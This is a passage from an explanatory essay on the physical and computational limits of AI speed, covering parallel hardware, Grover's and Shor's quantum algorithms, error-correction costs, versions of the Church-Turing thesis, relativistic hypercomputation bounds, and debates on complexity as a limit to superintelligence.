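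Neither comparison shows how much sooner a model would finish a task. People do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens about something a person sees at a glance. The model's speed advantage also seems to shrink slightly as tasks get longer. *Think Fast* estimates that a task that takes people ten times as long requires 15 times as many tokens. If so, the advantage falls by a third with every tenfold increase in length.

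The model in the example performs about 400 matrix multiplications in sequence for each token. Each entry in a result is a sum of about 10,000 products, which takes one multiplication step and 14 rounds of pairwise addition. The span of a token is therefore about 6,000 steps. If the chips also exchange results across the whole machine after each of the 400 matrix multiplications, the speed of light limits the machine's size. The table gives the longest each step could take and the widest the machine could be if nothing else caused delay.

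| Speed compared with speech | Tokens per second | Longest time per step | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 33,000 | 5 nanoseconds | 23 metres |
| 1 million times | 3.3 million | 50 picoseconds | 23 centimetres |
| 1 billion times | 3.3 billion | 0.05 picoseconds | 0.23 millimetres |

Today's transistors are fast enough for a 10,000-fold speedup, since they complete a clock cycle in well under a nanosecond. Present machines fall short because they also spend time accessing memory and exchanging data, which the comparison with neurons leaves out. A million-fold speedup would need steps several times shorter than a current clock cycle. At the H100's energy per operation, a machine that fast would also draw about 460 kilowatts in a space the size of a large shoebox.

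A billionfold speedup would require a different technology. Even at the Landauer limit, a machine 0.23 millimetres wide that erased ten bits per operation would release about 19 watts. That is some 60 million watts per square metre of its surface, about as much as the surface of the Sun emits. Reversible computing might reduce the heat, but nobody has a design for such a machine.

### Waiting for everything else

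An AI that reasons very fast may still have to wait for results, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, experiments often have to follow one another, and laws, institutions and people's habits change slowly. Amodei still expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speedup.

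By Amdahl's law, if a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments, thinking a billion times faster makes the project only 10 times as fast. In programming, writing 5,000 tokens takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 1.5 seconds at the speed NVIDIA reports. If the program then has to run tests for 30 seconds, the total time falls from 80 seconds to 31.5, so a model that writes 34 times as fast completes the cycle only 2.5 times as fast.

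However, the share of time spent waiting isn't fixed. A researcher with more time to think can choose better experiments, run several at once or replace some with simulations, and Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around many of the delays. A faster model could shorten most of the work in mathematics, which needs hardly any experiments. In drug development, faster reasoning doesn't shorten a clinical trial that follows patients for two years.

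## Quantum computers and search

The processors in the earlier sections each test one candidate at a time. A quantum computer can apply a test to a combination of many candidates in a single operation, but reading out the result gives only one of them, usually a wrong one. Grover's algorithm makes the right candidate more likely to appear and finds it among N candidates in about √N steps. These steps must run one after another, and each takes far longer than a step on an ordinary chip.

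### How Grover's algorithm works

A quantum bit, or *qubit*, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and n qubits can be in a combination of all 2^n strings of n bits. Each string has an *amplitude*, a number that may be negative, so amplitudes can cancel each other, unlike probabilities. Measuring the qubits produces one string, and the chance of getting a particular string is the square of its amplitude.

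*A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) describes how to find the one option among N that passes a test. The computer starts by giving every option the same amplitude, 1/√N. It then applies the test to all the options at once and reverses the sign of the amplitude of the one that passes. This doesn't yet change the probability of measuring that option, which is the square of its amplitude. Next, the computer reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude below the average ends up the same distance above it. The marked amplitude is negative, so it starts well below the average and ends up well above it. The computer repeats these two steps roughly (π/4)√N times, then measures the qubits.

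With eight options, each amplitude starts at 0.354, which gives a 12.5% chance of measuring the right option. After the marking, its amplitude is −0.354 and the average of all eight is 0.265. The reflection raises the marked amplitude to 0.884 and lowers the others to 0.177, so the chance of measuring the right option is 78%. A second round increases it to 95%, but a third reduces it to 33%. Each round rotates the state by the same angle, about 2/√N radians when N is large. A quarter turn in total brings the state to the right option, and further rounds rotate it past that point.

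The test must also leave no intermediate results in memory, because they would stop the amplitudes of different options from combining and the reflection would fail. The computer therefore runs the test forwards, marks the option, and runs the test backwards to clear its working memory, much as in Bennett's method for computing without erasing. This roughly doubles the length of each test.

### Why no quantum method does better

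Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that any quantum computer needs at least on the order of √N steps for an unstructured search of N options. Their proof compares two runs of the same program, one in which the test rejects every option and one in which it accepts only option y. A program that can find y must end the two runs in clearly different states.

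Each use of the test is a query. In the first run, a query's squared amplitudes on the N options add up to 1, so a typical option gets 1/N. If a query has squared amplitude q on option y, changing the answer for y moves the state by at most 2√q, which is 2/√N for a typical option. Even if these changes all point in the same direction, the states of the two runs differ by at most about 2T/√N after T queries. If T is a twentieth of √N, the distance is at most 0.1, and no measurement can reliably distinguish the two states.

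The argument also explains why the gain is quadratic. The distance can grow in proportion to the number of queries, and the chance of success grows as the square of the distance. After k queries, a classical program that tests options at random succeeds with probability k/N, while Grover's algorithm succeeds with probability about 4k^2/N as long as k is much smaller than √N.

In *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, Zalka (2008) refined the proof to show that no method has a higher chance of success than Grover's algorithm for any number of queries up to (π/4)√N. *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (2008) points out that proofs before Zalka's had left room for a method that was, say, 10% faster. Zalka also notes that stopping the algorithm early, and restarting if the answer is wrong, reduces the average number of queries by about 12%.

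These proofs cover only methods that treat the test as a black box. Bennett and colleagues emphasise that the proofs don't rule out a fast quantum algorithm for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm would have to use the details of the problem.

### One quantum computer against a billion processors

Suppose exactly one of the 10^24 sequences in the running example reaches the goal. Grover's algorithm finds it in about 8 × 10^11 iterations. If an iteration takes one millisecond, the search takes 25 years. A single classical processor would need 32 million years, but a billion of them would need 12 days. To beat the billion processors, the quantum computer would have to complete an iteration in less than 1.3 microseconds. In that time, it has to work out where 24 choices lead, test the result, undo the calculation and carry out the reflection.

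The exhaustive search takes 10^24 steps of work and has a span of only about a hundred steps. Grover's algorithm greatly reduces the work, but each iteration starts from the state left by the previous one, so the span increases to at least 8 × 10^11 steps.

A classical program can sometimes save as much work as Grover's algorithm by using the problem's structure. Searching from both ends, where the problem allows it, takes one processor about half an hour. But it needs 12.5 terabytes of storage, while Grover's algorithm needs about 80 qubits to represent a sequence, plus working memory for the test.

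### Many quantum computers

Splitting a search of N options evenly across p quantum computers makes it only √p times as fast, because each machine needs (π/4)√(N/p) iterations to search its N/p options. Zalka proved that essentially no better division exists, even if the machines work on a shared quantum state. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) describes a slightly faster scheme, but its relative advantage disappears as N grows.

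The table applies this to the search of 10^24 nodes, assuming that classical processors take one nanosecond per node and quantum computers take one millisecond per iteration.

| Number of machines | Classical | Quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 million years | 25 years |
| 1 million | 32 years | 9 days |
| 1 billion | 12 days | 7 hours |
| 1 trillion | 17 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1,000 trillion | 1 second | 25 seconds |

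With more than about 1.6 trillion machines of each kind, the classical ones are faster, because each machine's share of the options is too small for the quantum square-root speedup to make up for slower quantum steps. Comparing equal numbers of machines favours the quantum side, though, since a quantum computer is likely to cost far more than a classical processor. Matching the billion classical processors would take about 620,000 quantum computers.

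Distance limits both classical and quantum computers. In time t, signals can reach a number of machines proportional to t^3. Each quantum computer can search about t^2 options in that time, so together they can search about t^5, compared with t^4 in Fisher's bound for classical processors. The minimum time to search N options is therefore proportional to N^(1/5) instead of N^(1/4). For 10^24 options, that would be about 63,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors and assuming steps take equally long on both.

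A 128-bit encryption key is a harder target, with 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, possibilities. Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4) × 2^64 iterations, which would take about 460,000 years at one microsecond each. To finish within a year, an attacker would need about 210 billion machines, the square of 460,000, all running for the whole year. A 256-bit key would increase the number of iterations to about (π/4) × 2^128.

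Bitcoin mining is a similar search, in which computers try inputs to a scrambling function until one gives an acceptable output. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that classical hardware is still faster and costs less.

### Quantum search of a pruned tree

Many searches can reject a partial solution before completing it. A sudoku program that has placed two sevens in one row can go back and try something else without filling in the other squares. This is called *backtracking*. Plain Grover search can't do this because it tests only complete solutions. As Rennela, Brand and colleagues point out in *Hybrid divide-and-conquer approach for tree search algorithms* (2020), it may therefore have to search an exponentially larger space than a classical program.

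*Quantum walk speedup of backtracking algorithms* (Montanaro, 2016) showed how to apply a quantum speedup to the tree that remains after pruning. It uses a *quantum walk*, which spreads amplitude from the root by repeatedly mixing each node's amplitude with its children's, alternating between odd and even levels. The walk behaves differently if the tree contains a solution, and a standard quantum procedure detects the difference. To find the solution, the program can repeat this check on smaller and smaller subtrees.

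If the pruned tree has T nodes and a depth of n, the quantum program needs on the order of √T × n^(3/2) × log n tests to find a solution. In the running example, a heuristic that cuts ten options to three leaves 2.8 × 10^11 nodes. Ignoring constant factors, the quantum program needs 200 to 300 million tests, which take two or three days at a millisecond each. One classical processor searches the same tree in under five minutes. Because its steps are so slow, the quantum program is faster only on much larger trees.

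Classical programs also save time by stopping once they have a good enough answer. *Branch and bound*, for example, calculates the best result that each part of the tree could contain and skips parts that can't improve on the best solution so far. *Universal Quantum Speedup for Branch-and-Bound, Branch-and-Cut, and Tree-Search Algorithms* (Chakrabarti, Minssen and colleagues, 2022) gave a quantum version whose running time depends on how many nodes the classical program actually examines. If that number is Q and the depth of the tree is d, the quantum program needs about √Q × d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It therefore also takes fewer steps on problems where the classical program examines fewer nodes.

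This result also covers the kind of heuristic A* uses. In the earlier example, where the estimate was always half the true distance, A* examined about 10^8 states to find a 24-step plan. The quantum version would need about 240,000 steps to find it.

At a millisecond each, those 240,000 quantum steps take four minutes, while one classical processor finishes the same search in a tenth of a second. For a 48-step plan, A* examined about 10^16 states, which takes one classical processor 116 days. The quantum version would take about 56 days. Two classical processors sharing the work would take about as long, and three would be faster.

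Sequeira, Santos and Barbosa (2021) note in *Generalised Quantum Tree Search* that, for trees with uneven branching, earlier quantum methods had to allow for the largest number of options at every step, which could make them slower than a classical search. In the 8-puzzle, a 3 × 3 sliding puzzle, the empty square has four possible moves in the centre, three at an edge and two in a corner. Where fewer than four moves are legal, Wichert (2026), in *Beyond Worst-Case Branching*, fills the unused codes by repeating legal moves. A solution then appears several times, so finding it takes fewer iterations. If the nine positions are equally likely, the average number of moves is 2.67, and a search to depth 10 takes about 135 iterations instead of 1,024.

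Wichert recommends this approach for sliding puzzles and symbolic planning, and recommends quantum backtracking for problems with clear dead ends, such as sudoku and satisfying lists of logical conditions. Wichert estimates that quantum backtracking would be 117 times slower than this approach on the 8-puzzle at depth 10. Restoring a missing square root in the paper's formula lowers the estimate to about 92. Neither figure includes the unknown constant factors.

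Wichert also warns that quantum backtracking needs more qubits as the tree gets deeper and wider, and that a classical computer will be faster whenever the tree needs more reliable qubits than the hardware has. The number of qubits needed grows much more slowly than the tree, since Montanaro's method needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Rennela and colleagues propose giving a small quantum computer only the lower parts of the tree, while a classical computer handles the top. In *Quantum-accelerated constraint programming* (2021), Booth, O'Gorman and colleagues suggest a similar division for scheduling and planning software.

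### The cost of correcting errors

Qubits are easily disturbed, and a search with 10^12 iterations can tolerate almost no errors. Quantum computers can protect information by spreading each *logical* qubit over many *physical* ones and checking them repeatedly. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a simplified example with 729 physical qubits for each logical one. At that rate, the 80 logical qubits that describe a sequence in the running example would require about 58,000 physical qubits, excluding working memory.

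Babbush and colleagues argued in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) that quadratic speedups were unlikely to give an advantage with the error-correcting codes of the time, even under assumptions that favoured the quantum computer. If a quantum step takes C times as long as a classical one, a quadratic speedup saves time only when the number of options, N, is greater than roughly C^2. If each quantum step takes a millisecond, and the classical computer has a billion processors that each check one option per nanosecond, C is 10^15. The quantum computer is then faster only on searches of more than about 6 × 10^29 options, which would take it at least about 20,000 years.

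They found quartic speedups, which reduce N steps to the fourth root of N, much more promising. With the same C, a quantum computer would become faster than a classical one above about 10^20 options, after running for less than two minutes. But Grover's algorithm is optimal for unstructured search, so only problems with suitable structure can have a quartic speedup.

Later estimates are similar. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) puts the overhead for Grover search at around 10^13, including the effect of classical parallelism, so there would have to be more than about 10^26 options for Grover search to be faster than classical search. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) gives an example in which a quantum walk overtakes a classical method only after running for about 1,000 years, even under optimistic assumptions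 about hardware. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) notes that better error correction could change such estimates.

Errors in the test itself can also eliminate Grover's advantage. Earlier work proved that this happens with a constant error rate per query, but *Oracle Distillation* (2026) shows that the advantage can remain if the errors are local, meaning that each affects only a few qubits. Some of the advantage remains at error rates below about 0.05%, and nearly all of it remains as the rate approaches zero.

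### Shor's algorithm

Quantum computers gain far more on factoring than on unstructured search, because factoring has a structure they can exploit. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer can find these factors in polynomial time, which no known classical method can do. His result is a serious challenge to the extended Church-Turing thesis.

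Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it can take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. These are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. The second remainder, halfway through the pattern, is 4. Subtracting and adding 1 gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Some starting numbers don't work, so the algorithm may have to try another.

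For a large number, the pattern is far too long to write out. The quantum computer calculates the remainders for many powers in superposition, then applies a transformation that cancels most of the amplitudes. The remaining ones reveal the length of the pattern. Grover's algorithm has no such pattern to use, so it can only increase the correct answer's amplitude a little at a time.

The difference is enormous for RSA-2048, which uses 2,048-bit numbers. Grover's algorithm would take about 10^154 iterations to search for a factor among all numbers of up to 1,024 bits. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) cites an estimate that Shor's algorithm would need 2.7 billion basic logic operations on about 6,190 logical qubits. Some of the operations can run at the same time, which leaves about 2.1 billion in sequence. At one microsecond each, they would take about 36 minutes.

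Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen quickly. The simplified example with 729 physical qubits per logical qubit needs about 3 million. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduced the estimate to about 100,000 by using codes that store several logical qubits together. A month later, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimated 67,000 to 102,000 for a machine made of individually controlled atoms, depending on how many operations run in parallel.

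The newest estimate, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026), is based on superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error. A machine with 22,593 physical qubits would take 3.14 days, and one with about 611,000 would take 1.25 hours. Under less favourable assumptions, the smaller machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Nobody has yet built a large error-corrected quantum computer.

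The same advances would reduce the resources Grover search needs, and extra qubits could shorten each iteration by running parts of the test in parallel. But the iterations must still run one after another. At a microsecond per iteration, a machine that could break RSA-2048 in an hour would still need hundreds of thousands of years to find a 128-bit key.

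## The physical Church-Turing thesis and what it implies

Writers on AI sometimes cite the Church-Turing thesis to show that machines can do whatever a mind can, or that they will never solve some problems. The name covers at least three claims. The original thesis is about what a person can work out by following fixed rules. The physical thesis is about what any device can compute, and the extended thesis is about how efficiently it can do so. Quantum computers cast doubt only on the extended thesis.

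### What a person can work out by rule

In 1936, when Alan Turing published the paper behind the thesis, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing wanted to describe what such a person can do with pencil, paper and a fixed list of instructions. He imagined a machine with an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current symbol and state determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

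In *Physics and Computation*, Duwell gives the usual conditions for calling a method *effective*. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions and reach its result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to carry it out with only pencil and paper, and without insight or ingenuity. The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function for which an effective method exists.

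The logician Alonzo Church had proposed a very different definition of the same idea, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. Later definitions also cover the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, agree with Turing that a strict proof is impossible because the thesis connects a precise concept to an informal one. They still consider the case for it more than sufficient. Duwell calls the thesis almost a definition and points out that it implies nothing about what modern computers can do.

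No Turing machine can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could solve it. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if that program stops, and stops if that program runs forever. When given its own text, D therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

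### What a device can compute

A person changes one symbol at a time, but a machine can change many parts at once, so Turing's argument doesn't automatically cover machines. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy tried to close this gap. According to Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, Gandy laid down four principles for any discrete, deterministic machine:

- A fixed operation takes each state of the machine to the next.
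- Parts may contain smaller parts, but only to a limited number of levels.
- Each state can be put together from parts of limited size in exactly one way.
- What happens to a part in one step depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it.

Gandy justified the last principle by assuming that parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light, much the same assumptions as in Fisher's bound. He then proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine that satisfies his principles can. Each neighbourhood is limited, so there are only finitely many cases, and a Turing machine can look them up in a table and update one part after another. For example, in Conway's Game of Life, every cell of a grid changes at the same moment according to its neighbours. A Turing machine can produce the same pattern by updating the cells one at a time, though it takes longer.

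The theorem applies only to machines that obey the principles. Newtonian physics allows perfectly rigid rods and messengers of unlimited speed, which would violate the last principle. Copeland and Shagrir have described idealised machines, some Newtonian and some relativistic, that fall outside Gandy's class and compute functions no Turing machine can. Nayebi replies that such designs usually depend on something infinite or leave unclear how anyone would use the physics involved.

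In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch made a broader claim, and Stephen Wolfram independently made a similar one. In Copeland and Shagrir's wording, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The claim covers natural systems such as waterfalls as well as computers. Deutsch saw that it would fail if it required perfect simulation, because continuous quantities can take values that no Turing machine can compute.

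Copeland and Shagrir sort the physical theses by strength:

| Version | What it claims | A possible counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Turing machines can compute every function that a physical computing system computes | A computer that uses relativity to run forever |
| Bold (Deutsch and Wolfram) | Turing machines can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy | Waves from certain unusual starting conditions |
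| Super-bold | Turing machines can calculate every aspect of any physical system's behaviour | The spectral gap of some materials |

The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy a material can have and the next lowest. In 2015 Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every material, from a description of how neighbouring atoms interact, whether it has a gap. Their proof constructs artificial materials that have a gap or not depending on whether a given program halts. This does not refute the bold thesis, because a Turing machine may be able to simulate each step of a process without being able to answer every question about its outcome. For example, a Turing machine can run any program step by step, but no Turing machine can determine for every program whether it will halt.

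A physical process that produced random digits forever would also refute the super-bold version, because no program can predict the digits. But random digits don't let a computer compute any new functions. If a program that tosses coins gives the right answer more than half the time, an ordinary program can run it with every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer.

Copeland and Shagrir find no evidence that even the super-bold thesis is false in the actual universe, but think it is premature to call any of the three theses true. Aaronson is more confident. In *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, he says that the thesis, properly interpreted, has held up remarkably well since the 1930s, but that, if true, it is an empirical truth rather than a logical one.

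### How efficiently a device can compute

The extended thesis is the stronger claim that an ordinary computer, possibly one that makes random choices, can simulate any physically reasonable device with at most a polynomial slowdown. For example, a calculation that takes the device t steps might take the computer t^3 steps.

Quantum computers are consistent with both the original and the physical thesis, because an ordinary computer can simulate them by storing the amplitude of every string of qubits and updating the amplitudes at each step. This takes an enormous amount of time and memory. For 53 qubits, there are 9 × 10^15 amplitudes, which take up 72 petabytes at 8 bytes each. Every further qubit doubles the total, so 80 qubits have about 10^24 amplitudes. The ordinary computer can save memory by adding up the contributions of all possible histories one at a time, but the number of histories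 also grows exponentially. Both methods eventually give the same answers as the quantum computer.

The extended thesis is false if large quantum computers are possible and can quickly solve some problem that ordinary computers can't. Shor's algorithm, which would let a quantum computer factor large numbers quickly, is the best-known reason to think the thesis is false. But nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't also factor large numbers quickly, and *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) notes that virtually every claimed computational advantage of quantum machines rests on an unproven conjecture of this kind. Copeland and Shagrir add that some computer scientists don't accept the quantum computer that Shor's algorithm requires as a physically reasonable machine.

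Experiments have made that last objection harder to defend. In 2019 Google reported that a 53-qubit processor had sampled from a probability distribution that the supercomputers of the time were far too slow to sample from, and a Chinese group reported a similar result with light in 2020. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) cautions that better classical algorithms can later change the interpretation of such an experiment. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) argues that the strongest demonstrations have succeeded, but reports that less than half of the research community seems to believe it. An experiment of fixed size can't settle the matter, because the thesis is about how the required resources grow with problem size.

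Aaronson says that many researchers now consider the extended thesis false, and that one can replace the ordinary computer in it with a quantum one. The quantum version has no known counterexamples.

### A computer with unlimited time

*Hypercomputation* means computing something that no Turing machine can. A simple imaginary hypercomputer takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. It could solve the halting problem by running any program for one second and checking whether it had stopped. But its 144th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, a scale at which physicists have no tested theory of space and time.

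Relativity offers a more serious possibility, because two clocks that follow different paths between the same two meetings can measure different amounts of time. In a *Malament-Hogarth spacetime*, a computer can follow a path along which its clock runs forever, while an observer reaches, in a finite time on their own clock, a point whose past contains the computer's whole history. The computer runs a program and sends a signal only if the program stops. If the observer reaches that point without having received a signal, they know that the program never stops.

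Copeland and Shagrir regard a design by István Németi and colleagues as the most physically realistic version. The computer stays on Earth while the observer falls into a slowly rotating black hole. As the observer approaches a certain point, the computer's clock runs faster and faster relative to theirs, without limit. Németi argues that the observer could survive by following a carefully chosen path, because the black hole's rotation counteracts the forces that would otherwise tear the observer apart. The computer would still need power forever, and a program that never stops may need unlimited memory.

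### Borsten and Kim's bound

In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) argue that quantum effects block such schemes. They define the *time advantage* α as the time that passes for the computer divided by the time that passes for the observer. The physical thesis might be false if α could be infinite.

They begin with ordinary flat spacetime, where the observer can gain time only by accelerating, like the travelling twin who comes home younger. Suppose the observer accelerates steadily at a rate a for a time τ on their own clock, while the computer coasts between the same two meetings. The time that passes for the computer is

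(2c/a) sinh(aτ/2c),

where c is the speed of light and sinh x is (e^x − e^(−x))/2. For long trips, this grows exponentially with τ.

An accelerating observer also experiences empty space as warm. This is the Unruh effect, and the temperature is proportional to the acceleration. In natural units, where c, Boltzmann's constant and the reduced Planck constant ħ all equal 1, it is a/2π. An observer who can survive temperatures only up to T therefore can't accelerate at more than 2πT. Putting this into the formula gives the bound

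ln(α)/τ ≤ πT.

The advantage can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(πT) per unit of the observer's time, so α is finite whenever τ is. In ordinary units, the right-hand side is πk_BT/ħ.

The bound rules out an infinite advantage but sets no useful limit on a finite one, because heat would not limit a realistic traveller. At one g, the acceleration of gravity on Earth, the Unruh temperature is 4 × 10^-20 kelvin. If the Unruh temperature reached room temperature, the bound would allow ln(α) to increase by 10^14 every second, but the observer would have to accelerate at about 7 × 10^21 g.

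Ten years at one g for the observer gives the computer about 169 years to run, a factor of 17. This assumes that the observer is already passing the computer at 99.99% of the speed of light when the ten years begin. An observer who starts and finishes at rest beside the computer has to speed up and slow down on both the outward and return legs. The same formula, applied to each half of that trip, gives a total of only 25 years.

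| Traveller's time at one g | Computer's time, passing at high speed | Computer's time, starting and finishing at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 169 years | 25 years |
| 20 years | 29,000 years | 340 years |
| 30 years | 5.1 million years | 4,500 years |

A single processor needs 32 million years to search 10^24 nodes. Because of time dilation, a traveller starting from rest could return to the finished search after 64 years of their own time. But even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into light, would need a starting mass of about 7 × 10^28 kilograms, or 12,000 times the mass of the Earth, for every kilogram that came back. The traveller would also gain no advantage over a rival who stayed beside the computer, since 32 million years would still pass there before the search finished.

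### Other routes to unlimited time

Moving in a circle works less well than accelerating in a straight line, because the advantage depends on the radius and doesn't grow with time. At one g, a 17-fold advantage would require a circle about 280 light years in radius.

If space closed on itself like the surface of a cylinder, an observer could travel around it and return to the computer without accelerating, so there would be no Unruh heat. But quantum fields in a closed space have a small energy, called the Casimir energy, which would be greatly magnified for an observer moving close to the speed of light. Borsten and Kim find that this limits the advantage to a fixed amount for an observer who can survive only a given energy.

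Anti-de Sitter space, a theoretical universe with a negative cosmological constant, does allow an infinite advantage in classical relativity. The observer stays in place while the computer accelerates towards the edge of the universe. The trip takes forever by the computer's clock but a finite time by the observer's. The computer is exposed to a constant temperature T, at which particles with enough energy to destroy it are extremely rare, but over an unlimited time it is practically certain to hit one. Its expected lifetime is roughly e^(E/T), where E is the maximum energy it can survive, so the advantage is finite and obeys a bound of nearly the same form.

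Black holes are the most difficult case. They slowly evaporate, so the computer outside can't use one forever unless a bath of warm radiation keeps the black hole from shrinking. That radiation eventually destroys the computer, as in anti-de Sitter space. But the observer can fall through the black hole in as little time as they like, so a single fall could still exceed the bound. Borsten and Kim therefore apply the bound to the average over a long life. To exceed it, the observer would have to pass through the black hole's inner horizon and repeat the process elsewhere. Borsten and Kim argue that the observer burns up at the inner horizon, based on a proposed rule of quantum gravity called the no-transmission principle.

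The argument is therefore strong in flat spacetime and less certain for black holes. To rule out black holes that never evaporate, it also relies on the "swampland conjectures", unproven claims about which theories can be consistent with quantum gravity.

Borsten and Kim exclude observers made purely of information. If a mind could be sent as a signal at the speed of light and reflected back from a distant mirror, no time would pass for it while the computer worked. Quantum teleportation would have the same effect. An AI program can skip the wait more easily, because someone can pause it and restart it when the answer is ready. The wait is then zero from the program's point of view, but the computer takes just as long.

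### Undecidable problems

If the modest physical thesis is true, no AI will decide the halting problem for all programs, however it is built. The thesis doesn't limit the speed of an AI. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which would perform 5 × 10^50 operations per second, could compute the same functions as a clerk with a pencil if both had enough time and storage.

Undecidability is also a weaker obstacle than it sounds. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, an essay about AI that improves itself, points out that undecidability rules out only a program that answers correctly in every case. A program that may answer "don't know" can still answer correctly in many cases, and programmers can keep extending the range it covers. An AI that rewrites its own code can also choose code it can analyse.

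A real computer has finite memory, which makes its halting problem decidable in principle. A program that returns to an earlier state of the whole machine will repeat itself forever. With 80 bits of memory there are about 10^24 states, so a program that is still running after that many steps never stops. For larger memories this test takes far too many steps to be practical, but the halting theorem doesn't determine how many steps a cleverer analysis would need.

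The original Church-Turing thesis doesn't make human-level intelligence equivalent to a universal Turing machine, although Yampolskiy (2017) says it does in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He says this equivalence would explain why some experts regard the human level as a special point for AI to pass. But the thesis describes people following rules without insight, which is only a small part of what they do. A simple device with enough memory can also be a universal Turing machine without being intelligent. Universality means the device can run any program, but someone still has to find the right one.

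This also bears on Walsh's remark that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years to train might learn, and that an old Intel 286 processor could recognise live speech if it ran faster. Both may be right. The processor would succeed because people have already written speech recognition programs for it to run, but nobody knows whether longer training would enable a dog to learn chess.

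### Exponential problems and new hardware

The extended thesis does limit how much new hardware can speed up a computation. Suppose an ordinary computer can simulate any new device in at most the square of the time the device takes. If a problem needs 10^24 steps on the ordinary computer, the device must need at least 10^12, because otherwise the ordinary computer could solve the problem in fewer than 10^24 steps by simulating the device. With a fourth power instead of a square, the minimum is 10^6, the same reduction as in Fisher's bound for parallel machines. A method that takes exponentially many steps remains exponential, as it does on those machines.

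Quantum computers are the likely exception, but not for unstructured search, where the extended thesis would allow the square root that Grover's algorithm gives.

The thesis doesn't determine which problems need exponentially many steps. Suppose a planner must put a list of jobs in the cheapest order, where the cost of each job depends on the one before it. Checking every order of 24 jobs takes 24!, or about 6 × 10^23, steps. At a nanosecond per step, that is 20 million years. A computer a million times faster could handle only three or four more jobs in the same time. But a method that Held and Karp published in 1962 finds the best order for each subset of the jobs and reuses those results for larger subsets. It takes about n^2 × 2^n steps for n jobs, so the original computer could order 24 jobs in about ten seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially, but in 20 million years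 the same computer could order 66 jobs. An AI that discovered such a method would gain far more than one with better chips, and such a discovery is consistent with every version of the Church-Turing thesis.

### Walsh and Yampolskiy on complexity

Walsh's argument from complexity is one of six he gives against a runaway growth in machine intelligence. He says that even exponential improvements in computers won't keep up with methods whose running time grows faster than exponentially, such as checking every possible ordering of a set of items. No improvement will make undecidable problems decidable either. He concludes that unless machines go beyond traditional models of computation, complexity is likely to limit AI's performance on many problems. In 2016 he still expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

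Yampolskiy made much the same argument in 2015, and also claimed then that if P and NP are different, better solutions to some problems will come only from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. Held and Karp's method is a counterexample for exact solutions, and better algorithms can improve approximate solutions too.

By 2017 he was less convinced by the argument from complexity. He accepted that undecidable problems will stay undecidable but made the good point that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve them, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggested that quantum computing, or some undiscovered form of hypercomputation, would avoid most complexity limits. This argument is much weaker, because quantum computers offer large speedups on only some problems and nobody has a workable design for a hypercomputer.

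*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Yampolskiy, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people because its results mainly concern very large problems and the worst case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in ability can bring a large reward. In a contest, for example, an AI needs to plan only slightly better than its opponent, which faces the same exponential growth in computation.

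Complexity theory still has some use as a guide. In a LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI*, one commenter calls it a decent heuristic, especially when it considers how hard it is to find an approximate answer in the average case. For example, sorting a list has a fast method and is easy in practice, while simulating quantum systems has no known fast method on ordinary computers and is usually hard.

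### Processes that allow no shortcut

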